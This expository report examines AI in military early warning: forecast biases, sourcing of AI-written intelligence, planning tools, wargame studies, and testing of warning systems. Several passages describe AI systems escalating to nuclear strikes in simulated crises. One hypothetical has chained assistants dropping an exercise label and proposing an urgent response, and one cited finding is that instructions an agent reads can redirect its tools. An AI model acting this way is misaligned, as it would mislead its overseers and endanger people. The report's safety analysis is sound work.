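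Language models are also weak at updating forecasts when new evidence comes in. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), which studies how models reason about a crisis as it unfolds, cites earlier research in which models changed their forecasts too little and inconsistently. A model that updates too little is less likely to raise a false alert over one rumour, but it may also keep forecasting a high probability of attack after the troops that prompted the forecast have withdrawn.

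More seriously, these scores barely measure accuracy on rare attacks. Suppose an attack has a 0.1% chance each month. A forecaster who always says 0.1% gets a Brier score of about 0.0010. One who always says 5% overstates the danger by a factor of fifty and gets about 0.0034. The difference of 0.0024 is less than an eighth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, so it would hardly affect the average score on a benchmark full of questions with less certain outcomes. But a user with a 2% alert threshold would get an alert from the second forecaster every month.

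Language models may give false alerts because they can lean towards "yes" when asked whether an event will happen. In a warning system, "yes" usually means an attack. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models how likely 31 future events were. The models' average forecast was 57%, but only 45% of the events happened. Overall, the models were still about as accurate as a crowd of 925 people.

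A user can check for that bias by asking each question both ways. If a model gives 12% for "Will A attack B by June?" and 70% for "Will A refrain from attacking B until June?", the probabilities add up to 82% instead of 100%, so at least one is wrong. The probability of an attack by June should also never exceed the probability of one by December. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found that models that failed such checks more badly also tended to have worse Brier scores. An early-warning office can run these checks immediately, whereas collecting a record of real attacks to test the forecasts against would take decades. However, a model that overstates every risk by the same proportion can still pass all of them.

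Language models look good enough to contribute to geopolitical forecasts, and it would be strange for a warning office to ignore them. But their record on surprise attacks is still too thin to let a model's probability of one trigger action by itself. Superforecasters also have a thin record on such attacks.

### Sourcing, checking and marking reports

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets nine standards for analytic work by US intelligence agencies, should have caught the Chinese ship report. The first standard requires a report to describe the quality and credibility of its sources and to show which sources support which judgements. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* argues that AI-generated reports look like such work but lack the record behind it. A reviewer can ask a human author why a source was credible, but can't get a dependable answer by asking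 a language model about a paragraph it generated.

This goes a little too far, because the ship report did have a human author and officials did trace the mistake, though only after aircraft were in the air. To catch such mistakes earlier, analysts should attach a record to every important claim before they send a report. The record should give the claim's provenance: the source document, the exact passage, the source's reliability, and every step at which a person or program changed the wording. In the ship report, the words "nuclear weapons components" would have needed a line from the manifest or a passage from an intercept beside them, and the analyst would have had nothing to cite if neither existed.

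Software can catch invented quotations with almost no effort by checking that each quoted passage appears in the document. A person still has to open the original and judge whether the passage supports the claim, as experience with legal research tools shows. A second chatbot is a weaker check, particularly if it comes from the same developer and shares the same errors. The person should read the whole page, because a model can quote a sentence about pumps accurately and leave out the next one, which says they are for a dairy.

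Checking every claim in a report may take as much time as AI saved. If a two-page report makes 20 claims and each takes five minutes to check, the work takes an hour and 40 minutes. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI was already adding to the pressure to produce reports faster. When time is short, analysts can start with the claims that matter most to the decision. The decision to send armed troops onto the foreign ship depended on one claim, the identity of the cargo, which an analyst could have checked in a few minutes.

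*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) studies a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge a case independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. Under this procedure, someone would read the manifest before seeing the chatbot's answer. That guards against automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Several of CNN's sources saw this habit among younger analysts, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. The procedure works less well when the person and the AI system tend to make the same mistakes, because they then agree and the second person doesn't review the case.

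The last rule is to mark AI use on the report. US officials told CNN that the government has no single set of standards for verifying AI output. A general label such as "produced with AI assistance" would be easy to require but nearly useless once every report carried it. A better label would be attached to each claim and show what the model did, such as translating an intercept, identifying a cargo or only correcting the grammar, and whether a person has compared the claim with the original.

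The analyst should keep the question, the model's version and its first answer with the report. A reviewer could then see whether the question was leading, run it again to see whether the answer changes, and compare the first answer with the final text to see whether any "may" has become "is". If a claim later proves false, the agency can use the same record to correct every other report that used the claim.

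## Using AI for war planning and war games

Planning software works out what each side in a conflict could do next. It can base its plans on a false alert from elsewhere, and it can also cause one if people mistake a planning or training scenario for a report of real events.

### What planning tools do

Military staffs plan by comparing courses of action, or sequences of moves. A course of action might specify which aircraft will strike which target, from which direction, and with what fuel and escort. A planning tool generates many of these for its own side and some for the enemy, simulates how they would play out against each other, and ranks them by losses, time or chance of success. The idea predates language models. In 1980 RAND, an American research institute, began building a war game for the Pentagon in which computer programs could play both the United States and the Soviet Union.

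The best public evidence on current tools comes from the DASH experiments that the US Air Force ran in 2025. In the second experiment, people and AI tools planned strikes on given targets with given aircraft and weapons. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. An Air Force general said the errors were subtle, such as overlooking the right kind of sensor for the weather, and that the developers had only two weeks to write the software.

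Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reports that the AI tools were about as accurate as people, and that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid. At that rate, 300 plans would include 90 faulty ones, and finding them by hand would take a staff officer all the time the software had saved.

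AI tools did much better in the third experiment. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley), an official Air Force account, reports that 97% of the best tools' plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% for people, who took about 19 minutes. These figures compare the best tools with typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training does not usually cover this kind of scenario, which may explain part of the low human score.

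A plan is viable if the forces could carry it out. The 97% figure does not measure whether the enemy will do what the plan assumes. For example, a plan to defend an airfield against a raid can be viable even if nobody is preparing one.

### Worst-case plans read as forecasts

American military staffs usually write at least two enemy courses of action, the most likely and the most dangerous, and use the most dangerous one to test their own plan. It becomes a false warning if a reader mistakes it for a prediction, and the way software ranks and counts plans makes that mistake easy.

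Suppose a tool ranks enemy plans by expected damage, which is probability multiplied by loss. It gives a border raid a 30% chance and a loss of 2 units, and a surprise missile attack on every airfield a 0.5% chance and a loss of 200 units. The expected damage is 0.6 for the raid and 1.0 for the missile attack, so the missile attack ranks first. That order is sensible for deciding what to defend against, but a minister who sees the missile attack listed as "enemy option 1" on a slide may think it is the most likely plan, when the raid is 60 times as likely.

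Simulated percentages can mislead because the simulations usually start with a war. If the enemy opens with missiles in 700 of 1,000 simulated wars, the tool may display 70%, which is the chance of a missile attack if a war begins. If wars begin in 1 month out of 1,000, the chance of a missile attack this month is 0.07%, so anyone who reads the 70% as the risk for this month overestimates it by a factor of 1,000. The 70% also depends on how the simulated enemy was programmed.

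A language model can write a worst-case scenario in seconds, complete with unit names, timings and a motive. People tend to judge a detailed scenario like this more probable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable.

There is no well-documented case of an AI planning tool causing a false warning in this way, so nobody knows how often it happens. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, makes the related argument that a recommendation may bias leaders towards acting when they cannot see its basis. An inexpensive remedy is for the display to show probability and damage in separate columns and put the words "if war begins" beside every simulated percentage, while the warning staff estimate the chance of war itself.

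### Exercise data in live systems

On 9 November 1979, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian headquarters that watches for missile attacks, reported a Soviet missile attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly loaded a NORAD computer with a training tape that simulated a large attack. American air-defence aircraft took off. About six minutes later, satellites had still not confirmed any missiles, and officials decided against retaliation.

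Accounts differ on how far the alarm spread. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, which relies on an American diplomatic account from the time, says no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status. That claim is harder to believe given documents published by the National Security Archive, which show that the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 together led to alert actions by bomber and missile forces. The Soviet leadership had also complained about the incident, which gave American diplomats a reason to play it down.

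The satellites could expose the error because the training data had not reached them. An article published in Eurasia Review in October 2026 argues that linked AI tools could make such a check much harder. It gives a hypothetical example in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike from a multinational exercise, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The exercise label is lost along the way, and an officer receives three documents that agree only because they all come from the same invented event.

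The article presents this chain as hypothetical. It mentions two recent events, an AI planning experiment by a US Army corps with British and Polish partners and a NATO exercise with about 8,000 participants, and notes that neither announcement reported a breach caused by AI. Still, each step is ordinary. Language models already drop qualifying words when they summarise, and they could drop the word "exercise" in the same way. An invented intelligence report could also go uncorrected for longer than the 1979 alarm did, because satellites can rule out a missile attack within minutes but cannot disprove a report that a foreign government has secretly decided to mobilise.

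A training tool could also affect operations directly if it had access to live messaging or equipment controls. Eurasia Review cites work by the US standards institute, NIST, showing that instructions an AI agent encounters can redirect its use of tools. A simulated order could then reach a real unit even if no officer mistook the simulated war for a real one.

### Language models in simulated crises

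A planning tool built on a language model might also favour drastic options. Several teams have tested this by having models play the role of states in a crisis. These experiments measure how often a model escalates, but not how often it gives false warnings, and a model could escalate often while judging its opponent correctly.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. In each game, a single model played eight invented nations, each choosing from 27 actions every day for 14 simulated days. The experiment tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, which lacks the usual safety training. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points (a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack), for 150 games in total. All five models showed sudden escalation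 that was hard to predict. The nations tended to build up arms against each other and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to the scenario's wording. These two studies are now mostly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models several times since.

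The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used written questions instead of games. Its *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios, with 66,000 question-answer pairs. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom.

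A larger test followed in August 2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) had eight models advise real states in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. It repeated every question five times with the answer options in random order and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, so a staff that asks once learns little about what the model usually recommends.

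Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players chose in secret from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender (−95 points) to all-out nuclear war (1,000). Claude reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe option, but a rule that simulated accidents randomly raised its choice.

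No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but the rules partly explain it. Each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so making concessions usually meant losing ground. Deadlines also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one, mostly because it became much more aggressive.

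### How models read an opponent's intentions

A false warning is a mistake about what the other side will do, and most of these experiments do not have the models predict that. Lamparth and colleagues came close to doing so, and according to Payne, their models could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. A model with that weakness would probably give similar advice about a cautious government and a reckless one.

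Payne's own experiment tests the question more directly, because each model had to forecast its opponent's next move before choosing its own. The table shows the models' forecasting errors in points on the escalation scale.

| Model | Average error | Average bias | Forecasts within 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% |

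Gemini tended to overpredict aggression, a bias that would cause false alerts in a warning system. GPT-5.2 tended to underpredict it, and 11% of its forecasts were too low by 200 points or more. But the published averages do not show how often a model predicted an attack that did not happen.

The scale also obscures the most important distinction, which is between an exercise and an attack. A large military exercise scores 40 points and a full-scale conventional assault scores 80, so a forecast of an assault counts as within 50 points even if the opponent only holds an exercise. Payne has released the full results, so another researcher could count these cases. Even then, the rate of such errors would not apply to peacetime, because every game began in a crisis and included nuclear threats.

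One of Payne's scenarios resembles a test of a false warning. The player reads that intelligence agencies report "with high confidence" that the opponent is preparing a massive nuclear strike. The player also reads that whoever strikes first will probably survive. The opponent was another model that had not yet chosen its moves, so no strike was certain. Claude opened its game against Gemini by pulling its forces back, reasoning that the intelligence might be flawed. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack by the fourth turn.

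These games are weak evidence about how the models handle warnings. GPT-5.2 had signalled a final nuclear warning for three turns in a row before Gemini attacked, so Gemini was responding to more than the briefing. A better experiment would use the same briefing in many games, with an opponent programmed to attack in half of them and stay peaceful in the rest. A model that judges intentions well would strike or raise the alarm much less often against the peaceful opponent.

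### Prompts and invented scenarios

Critics object that these results depend heavily on the prompts and settings. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. Each action has a score, from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear attack. The average score fell by 57%, from 6.37 with the original prompt to 2.76 when the prompt also told the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation. Reducing the randomness of the output almost to zero cut the score by 48%. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

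Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result is good evidence against treating escalation as a fixed trait of a model, although it comes from one model and ten runs of each version. It also shows that a simple instruction can reduce escalation more than background reading does. But the instruction makes the model more cautious in general, so it would presumably lower the escalation score even when an attack was coming. In a warning system, it could replace false alerts with missed attacks.

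Rivera and colleagues accept that their prompts probably affected the results, but argue that armed forces will also give their models goals and historical background, so the experiments can still reveal risks. Payne answers a similar objection, that his invented states might have steered the models because they resemble the Cold War powers. He replies that each model kept its own style whichever side it played, and that the three models behaved very differently with the same briefings.

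These replies are persuasive about differences between models but much less so about absolute rates. If 86% of Claude's games reached the level of nuclear use, that is weak evidence of what a real staff would do with different rules and a reason to fear nuclear war. Sensitivity to prompts is also a risk in itself. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often. Officers are most likely to write such sentences in a real crisis, possibly because of a false alert.

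### Keeping exercises separate from operations

The first safeguard is a label that stays with exercise material when it is copied. Armed forces already put the word "exercise" in training messages, but a summary can leave it out. The label should also be a data field that software automatically attaches to every summary, briefing and translation made from the original. If a report draws on 20 real items and one exercise item, the whole report should carry the label until someone removes the fictional item. A report with no label should count as unverified. The label can still be lost when someone retypes a paragraph or reads it over the telephone, so an officer must also trace any alarming claim back to an event outside the exercise.

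Labels that mark exercise data as fictional can also cause software to miss a real attack. If an attack begins during an exercise, a unit may report it through a training system, and software that rejects everything marked as fictional would block the warning. The software should send such reports to a person instead of discarding them.

Running exercises on separate networks reduces the need to rely on labels. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, new procedures after the 1979 alarm prevented training tapes from running on NORAD's main system. Such procedures could not prevent the false warnings that worn-out computer chips caused in 1979 and 1980. Full separation is impractical for exercises that use real ships, aircraft and radios.

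Where the systems have to connect, Eurasia Review recommends narrow permissions that expire. For example, a training tool might be allowed to message one squadron until 18:00 on Friday, with a named officer responsible. Moving anything into real operations would need a separate decision. The receiving system has to enforce these limits, because writing "exercise only" in a model's prompt does not stop a message from arriving.

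Exercise directors can then test the arrangement by planting errors. They might remove a label, replay an old briefing or send a simulated order towards a live system. They should record what the software blocked, what reached a person, and whether other tools carried on after the first one stopped. Even if a system catches all 30 planted errors, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%.

The planted errors could cause a false alert, so a duty officer outside the test needs a list of them and the authority to stop the test. The directors should also plant some messages that represent real events, to check that the filters let true warnings through.

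## Testing a system before anyone relies on it

A forecasting model can do well in a test without being useful to the people who later depend on its alerts. This can happen because its training data included some of the test answers, or because its developers chose a measure that gives high scores to the wrong forecasts.

### Testing on later periods

The first test is to train the model on earlier data and have it forecast a later period. Some developers pick the test months at random instead. If a civil war lasts 60 months and a random fifth of them go into the test, the model will train on about 48 months of the same war. It can then do well by filling gaps in that war, which is much easier than forecasting next year.

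Splitting training and test data by date can still make a model look more accurate than it would be in use. In the VIEWS forecasting challenge, teams forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using data that ended the previous October. For those years, Hegre and colleagues had UCDP's final death counts, which its coders had had time to correct, but for early 2024 they had only provisional counts. Testing on corrected counts therefore gives a model better data than it would have had at the time. Developers can avoid this by saving a copy of the data each month as they arrive and running later tests on those copies.

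One or two years of good forecasts are weak evidence that a system will do well the next year. Mittermaier and colleagues tried choosing between regional and general versions of their model based on which had recently performed better. Using one or two years of results to choose worked worse than using three, probably because performance varied so much from year to year.

Language models need a stricter test, like ForecastBench or KalshiBench, that uses only events from after the training text was collected.

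### Data leakage in civil-war research

Data leakage means that information from the test period reaches the model during training. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023), lists reports of leakage in 17 research fields, affecting 294 papers. It also re-examines work on civil-war prediction, where many researchers believed that complex machine-learning models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method.

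Twelve papers came with enough code and data to check. Four had leakage, and those four were the ones that claimed a large advantage for complex models.

The most common problem came from missing data. Statistics on poor countries at war have many gaps, which researchers fill with estimates based on the other records. One team filled the gaps in the training and test data together, and two later papers reused the resulting file. Suppose a country's income for 1995 is missing and a civil war began there that year. If the program that fills the gaps can use the whole table, including the column that records wars, it may insert an income typical of countries where wars began. The inserted number then contains information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict. A flexible model with hundreds of decision trees can use that information, while logistic regression mostly cannot, so the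 leak makes the complex model look better by comparison.

Two of the papers also split time-ordered data at random, and one used inputs that were close substitutes for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead over logistic regression in area under the ROC curve shrank from 0.14 to less than 0.02.

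This shows how easily a whole field can believe in an advantage that doesn't exist. The errors were visible only in the code and data, not in the papers. The 2024 review of warning systems by Rød and colleagues found that developers needed to make their code and data more open. Complex models may still be useful for forecasting conflict. The data sets were small, with few wars to learn from, and Mueller and Rauh later got a real improvement in long-peaceful countries by adding news text.

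A buyer can ask the developer to delete every record dated after the forecast date, rebuild all the inputs from the raw data and run the forecast again. If the forecast changes, the original used information from after that date.

### Scoring the probabilities

The score for a probability forecast should account for how close each probability was to 0 or 1. The Brier score does this by squaring the errors, and a lower score is better. Suppose four forecasters cover ten border districts for a month, and an attack happens only in the first district.

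| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% everywhere | 0.100 |
| 10% everywhere | 0.090 |
| 90% in the first district, 90% in one quiet district, 0% elsewhere | 0.082 |
| 60% in the first district, 20% in two quiet districts, 0% elsewhere | 0.024 |

The forecaster who said 90% twice was the most confident about the real attack but scored hardly better than one who gave every district the same number. Nearly all of the penalty for the two 90% forecasts comes from the false alert, which adds 0.9², or 0.81, before averaging. A 20% warning about a quiet district adds only 0.04.

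The Brier score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate or hold back. If the real probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Without the squaring, the expected score would be p + q(1 − 2p), which is lowest at q = 0 whenever p is below 50%. A forecaster who believed that the risk of an attack was 30% would do best by saying that there was none.

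Scores for rare events are hard to interpret without a baseline. If an attack has a 0.1% chance each month, a forecaster who always says 5% still gets an excellent-looking Brier score. A skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's score to the baseline's, makes the error obvious. Against a constant forecast of 0.1%, the 5% forecast has a skill score of −240%.

Forecasts of death tolls need a score that can handle more than yes-or-no outcomes. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this by splitting a forecast into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there will be no deaths, at most one, or at most two. It squares the error on each question and adds the results, so a lower score is better. If a forecast gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 100, it scores 1 if nobody dies and 81 if 100 people do. A forecast that gives a 100% chance of no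 deaths scores 0 if nobody dies and 100 if 100 people do.

If the true probability is 10%, the first forecast scores 9 on average and the forecast of no deaths scores 10. The first forecast's score is better by only 10%, and with a 1% risk it would be better by only 1%. A warning that would matter a great deal to an aid agency can therefore make very little difference to the CRPS.

### How a score can reward silence

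In the VIEWS team's earlier competition, which *United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) describes, teams instead forecast the change in monthly deaths in African countries and grid squares, on a logarithmic scale. The organisers wanted to reward forecasts that got the direction right, since an official has very different problems when violence is rising and when it is falling. They designed a score called TADDA, which took the distance between the forecast and the actual change and added a penalty if the forecast pointed the wrong way by more than about 5%.

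A model that always predicted no change beat every entry when the scoring added a penalty for predicting the wrong direction. Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023) explained why in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*. A forecast of no change never gets the extra penalty because it can't point the wrong way, while a forecast of a large rise can be penalized for both its distance from the actual change and its direction.

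The forecast with the best expected TADDA score depends on the forecaster's beliefs about the future. If a forecaster sees a 55% chance of a rise of more than 5% and a 20% chance of a similar fall, the best forecast is a rise of exactly 5%, even if the forecaster expects any rise to be enormous. To justify a larger number, the forecaster would have to be more than 60% sure of a rise.

In another of their examples, the forecaster expected an average rise of 0.167 on the logarithmic scale, but the forecast with the best expected TADDA score was 0.06. Predicting no change had a slightly better expected score (0.216) than reporting the true average (0.219).

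The same thing happened with real data. For African countries between 2017 and 2019, the no-change model had an average TADDA score of 0.374, better than the 0.385 for the combined VIEWS forecast. Under the mean squared error, which the organisers had announced before the competition, VIEWS did much better, at 0.559 against 0.800. Bracher and colleagues also built a very simple forecast from the previous nine months of deaths and adjusted it to suit TADDA. It scored 0.363, so a forecast tailored to the score could beat the no-change model.

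The competition's outside judges noticed the problem and relied mainly on the squared error. A ministry that chose its warning system by TADDA would probably have bought one that almost never warned of an escalation. The system would have raised very few false alerts and scored well despite being of little use. A contract that pays only for recall encourages false alerts, because a vendor can catch every attack by raising an alert every day. Buyers should decide how much harm a false alert and a missed attack would do them before they choose a measure, and then check which forecast would score best on it.

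### The VIEWS challenge

The strongest ordinary test is to publish forecasts before the events, because then neither leakage nor a quiet change to the model can improve the results. The VIEWS team ran such a test with funding from the German foreign ministry. Thirteen teams submitted 24 models by 23 June 2024, and PRIO published their forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 on a public website. The teams could forecast deaths in state-based conflict by country, by grid square in Africa and the Middle East, or both.

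Each forecast consisted of up to 1,000 possible death tolls for a place and month. CRPS was the main measure. The judges, who included people from the German foreign ministry and the UN's humanitarian office, were to give roughly equal weight to the forecasts for the live year and those for 2018 to 2023.

The organisers also scored several simple forecasts. The table shows their average CRPS for countries, and lower is better.

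| Simple forecast | 2018–2022 | 2023 | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Same as the last known month | 54.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| Random months from anywhere in the past 20 years | 56.9 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| Any of the country's past 12 months, equally likely | 49.2 | 50.4 | 49.4 |

For five years, assuming that the last known month would repeat worked slightly better than assuming peace everywhere. But repeating the last month failed so badly after the truce in Tigray that it was by far the worst of the four methods over the whole period.

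The last forecast in the table, which the organisers call Conflictology, borrows a method from weather forecasting. If a country had no deaths in nine of the past 12 months, Conflictology gives a 75% chance of none next month. It uses no news, economic data or machine learning. The organisers added it after the challenge had begun, although one team had already entered a model based on the same idea. In February 2025, more than halfway through the live year, PRIO reported that Conflictology was ahead of all the entries for both countries and grid squares.

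The entries did better in the final ranking, at least for grid squares. According to Mittermaier and colleagues, their tree-based model finished first among the grid-square entries, but this doesn't show whether it also beat Conflictology.

Their model's gains in earlier years were small. The general version beat the best simple forecast by about 10% in 2018, by 4% or 5% in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and by less than half a percent in 2021 and 2022, the two deadliest years. Across the six years, the model's average score rose and fell almost exactly with the number of people killed. A few squares with enormous death tolls, which none of the forecasts anticipated, therefore determined most of the score, and the model's forecasts for thousands of ordinary squares barely affected it.

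A secondary measure, the log score, measures only the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened. It turned out to depend heavily on how many outcomes a forecast contains, because the organisers sorted death tolls into 11 ranges and added one imaginary outcome to each to avoid infinite penalties. If a forecast consists of 12 quiet months, only 13 of the resulting 23 outcomes, or 57%, are at zero. If someone first copies the 12 months until there are 1,000 outcomes, 99% are at zero. Mittermaier and colleagues give Conflictology a log score of 0.87 for 2023, apparently without the copying, while Hegre and colleagues give 0.10. Lower scores are better, and the tree model's 0.09 is about a tenth of the first figure but only slightly below the second.

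The challenge is the best public evidence on how well conflict models forecast, and it is rather discouraging for complicated models. But it is of little use for judging false alerts, because the organisers scored forecasts of death tolls and set no alert threshold. The forecasts are public, so a researcher could apply a threshold, such as a 10% chance of at least 25 deaths, and count each model's false alerts. That count would be more useful to a warning office than another ranking by CRPS. The Canadian defence department is running a similar challenge with PRIO's help, and asks entrants for machine-generated explanations along with their forecasts. Explanations would make it easier to see why a false alert happened.

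### Replaying exercises and near-crises

Most tests of forecasting models focus on wars that happened. To find false alerts, testers also have to run the system on periods when no war broke out, especially those when one seemed imminent.

Many periods of military tension have ended without war. India and Pakistan kept hundreds of thousands of troops facing each other for most of 2002 without going to war. Indian and Chinese soldiers confronted each other at Doklam, in the Himalayas, for about ten weeks in 2017 and then withdrew. That same year, some Western commentators feared that Russia would leave troops in Belarus after its Zapad exercise, but it did not. A system that gives a high probability of attack in all three cases may have learned only to detect tension.

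Ordinary months are a much easier test, and testing only on them can badly mislead a buyer. Suppose a system monitors ten borders for ten years, for a total of 1,200 months. Two of those months come just before an attack, 40 contain a large exercise or a standoff, and 1,158 are ordinary. The system raises an alert in 80% of the months before attacks, 25% of the months with an exercise or standoff, and 0.5% of the ordinary months.

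On average, the system will raise 1.6 correct alerts and about 16 false ones (10 in tense months and about 6 in ordinary months), so about 9% of its alerts will be right. If the testers had used only ordinary months and applied their 0.5% false-alert rate to tense months too, they would have expected 21%. A test with ten attacks and ten standoffs can show whether the system tells them apart, but it will also greatly overstate the system's precision, because real standoffs are far more common than attacks.

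The testers should decide which cases count as near-crises before they see the system's output. Otherwise they will be tempted to reclassify an embarrassing false alert as a reasonable warning. They could easily disagree, for example, about how to classify an alert during the Russian build-up of spring 2021. They should also hide the list of cases from the developers, since a developer who knows that Zapad 2017 is on it can adjust the model until it no longer raises an alert for that exercise.

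Testers need data from many quiet periods to show that a system rarely raises false alerts. If it raises none in n independent quiet periods, its true false-alert rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For example, a system that raises none in 60 exercises could still have a rate of 5%. To show that the rate is below 0.1% a month, testers would need about 3,000 quiet months without a false alert, or 25 years of data on ten borders. They would need more if the borders aren't independent, which is likely because one regional crisis can affect several at once.

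### Running the system unseen

After these tests, an organisation can run the system live beside its existing warning staff without showing them the alerts. This can reveal problems that a replay leaves out, such as late data, broken feeds and updates that staff forget to install.

Hiding the alerts keeps the comparison between analysts and the system valid. If analysts see an alert, their forecast is no longer independent of the system's. Once a government has acted on an alert, nobody can score it reliably.

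If the trial keeps alerts secret from the warning staff, they can't act on one that turns out to be right. Before the trial starts, the organisation should name someone outside the warning staff who sees every alert and can pass one on if it points to evidence that the staff lack. The trial then has to leave out that case, but this is a small loss.

During the trial, the software should automatically log every alert's time, place and period, the stated probability, the threshold, the version of the model and the data it used. Nobody should be able to edit these entries later. The log should also include probabilities that fell below the threshold, because without them nobody can measure calibration or work out how many false alerts a different threshold would have produced. Testers should set a rule in advance for whether a warning repeated every day for a month counts as one alert or 30.

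People who have not seen the log should then decide what happened in each place and period, because someone who knows that the system raised an alert may look harder for an incident that fits it.

A year of testing is usually enough to learn something about false alerts but not about missed attacks. If the system raises five alerts a month and 40% of them are right, the estimate of that percentage after a year has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points. There may be no major attack in that year, and so no chance to see whether the system would miss one.

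### What deployed systems have disclosed

Few systems have had a public test like this. The main exception is EMBERS, a system for predicting civil unrest that researchers led by Virginia Tech built for IARPA. From November 2012, it issued forecasts of protests in ten Latin American countries. *"Beating the news" with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes how it combined separate models of news, blogs, Twitter posts and economic data.

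MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, scored the alerts against a list of actual protests that analysts had compiled from newspapers. Each alert stated the date, place and type of protest and the group that would take part, and could earn partial credit for each of these details. IARPA set yearly targets for precision, recall and lead time, so the developers could not choose a flattering measure afterwards.

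*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports that roughly six in ten alerts matched a protest in the first year and around nine in ten in the later years, so the share of false alerts is known. But protests are common in these countries, so high precision is much easier to reach than it would be for invasions. An alert could also count as a match without being right on every detail. The results are good evidence that independent scoring of live alerts is practical, but they give little reason to expect the same precision in predicting wars.

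Much less is known about Raven Sentry, which American intelligence officers in Afghanistan developed from 2019 to predict attacks on provincial and district centres. It used weather, news, social media and commercial satellite images, according to *Raven Sentry* (2024), a history by Thomas Spahr, an army colonel. It learned, for instance, that attacks were more likely on mild, dry nights with little moonlight. Spahr reports that it had reached about 70% accuracy by October 2020. The US withdrawal ended the project the following year.

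The number of false alerts is not public, and it can't be worked out from the 70% figure. If 70% of the alerts were right, three in ten were false. But the figure could instead mean that the system classified 70% of all cases correctly, in which case most of the alerts could have been false. Suppose attacks occur in 10% of district-weeks, and the system is right about 70% of those with attacks and 70% of those without. In 1,000 district-weeks, it will raise 70 correct alerts and 270 false ones, so only about one alert in five will be right. Spahr had a senior role in intelligence in Afghanistan at the time, so his account is well informed, but it is not an independent evaluation.

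The claim by Rhombus Power, a Californian company that sells AI analysis to governments, is weaker still. The Associated Press (2024), in *US intelligence agencies' embrace of generative AI is at once wary and urgent*, reported that the company had predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine with 80% certainty four months ahead, which would have been in late October 2021. Many European governments doubted until the last days that an invasion was coming, so the forecast would have been impressive, but American officials were already alarmed by late October, and the head of the CIA flew to Moscow in early November to warn against an attack.

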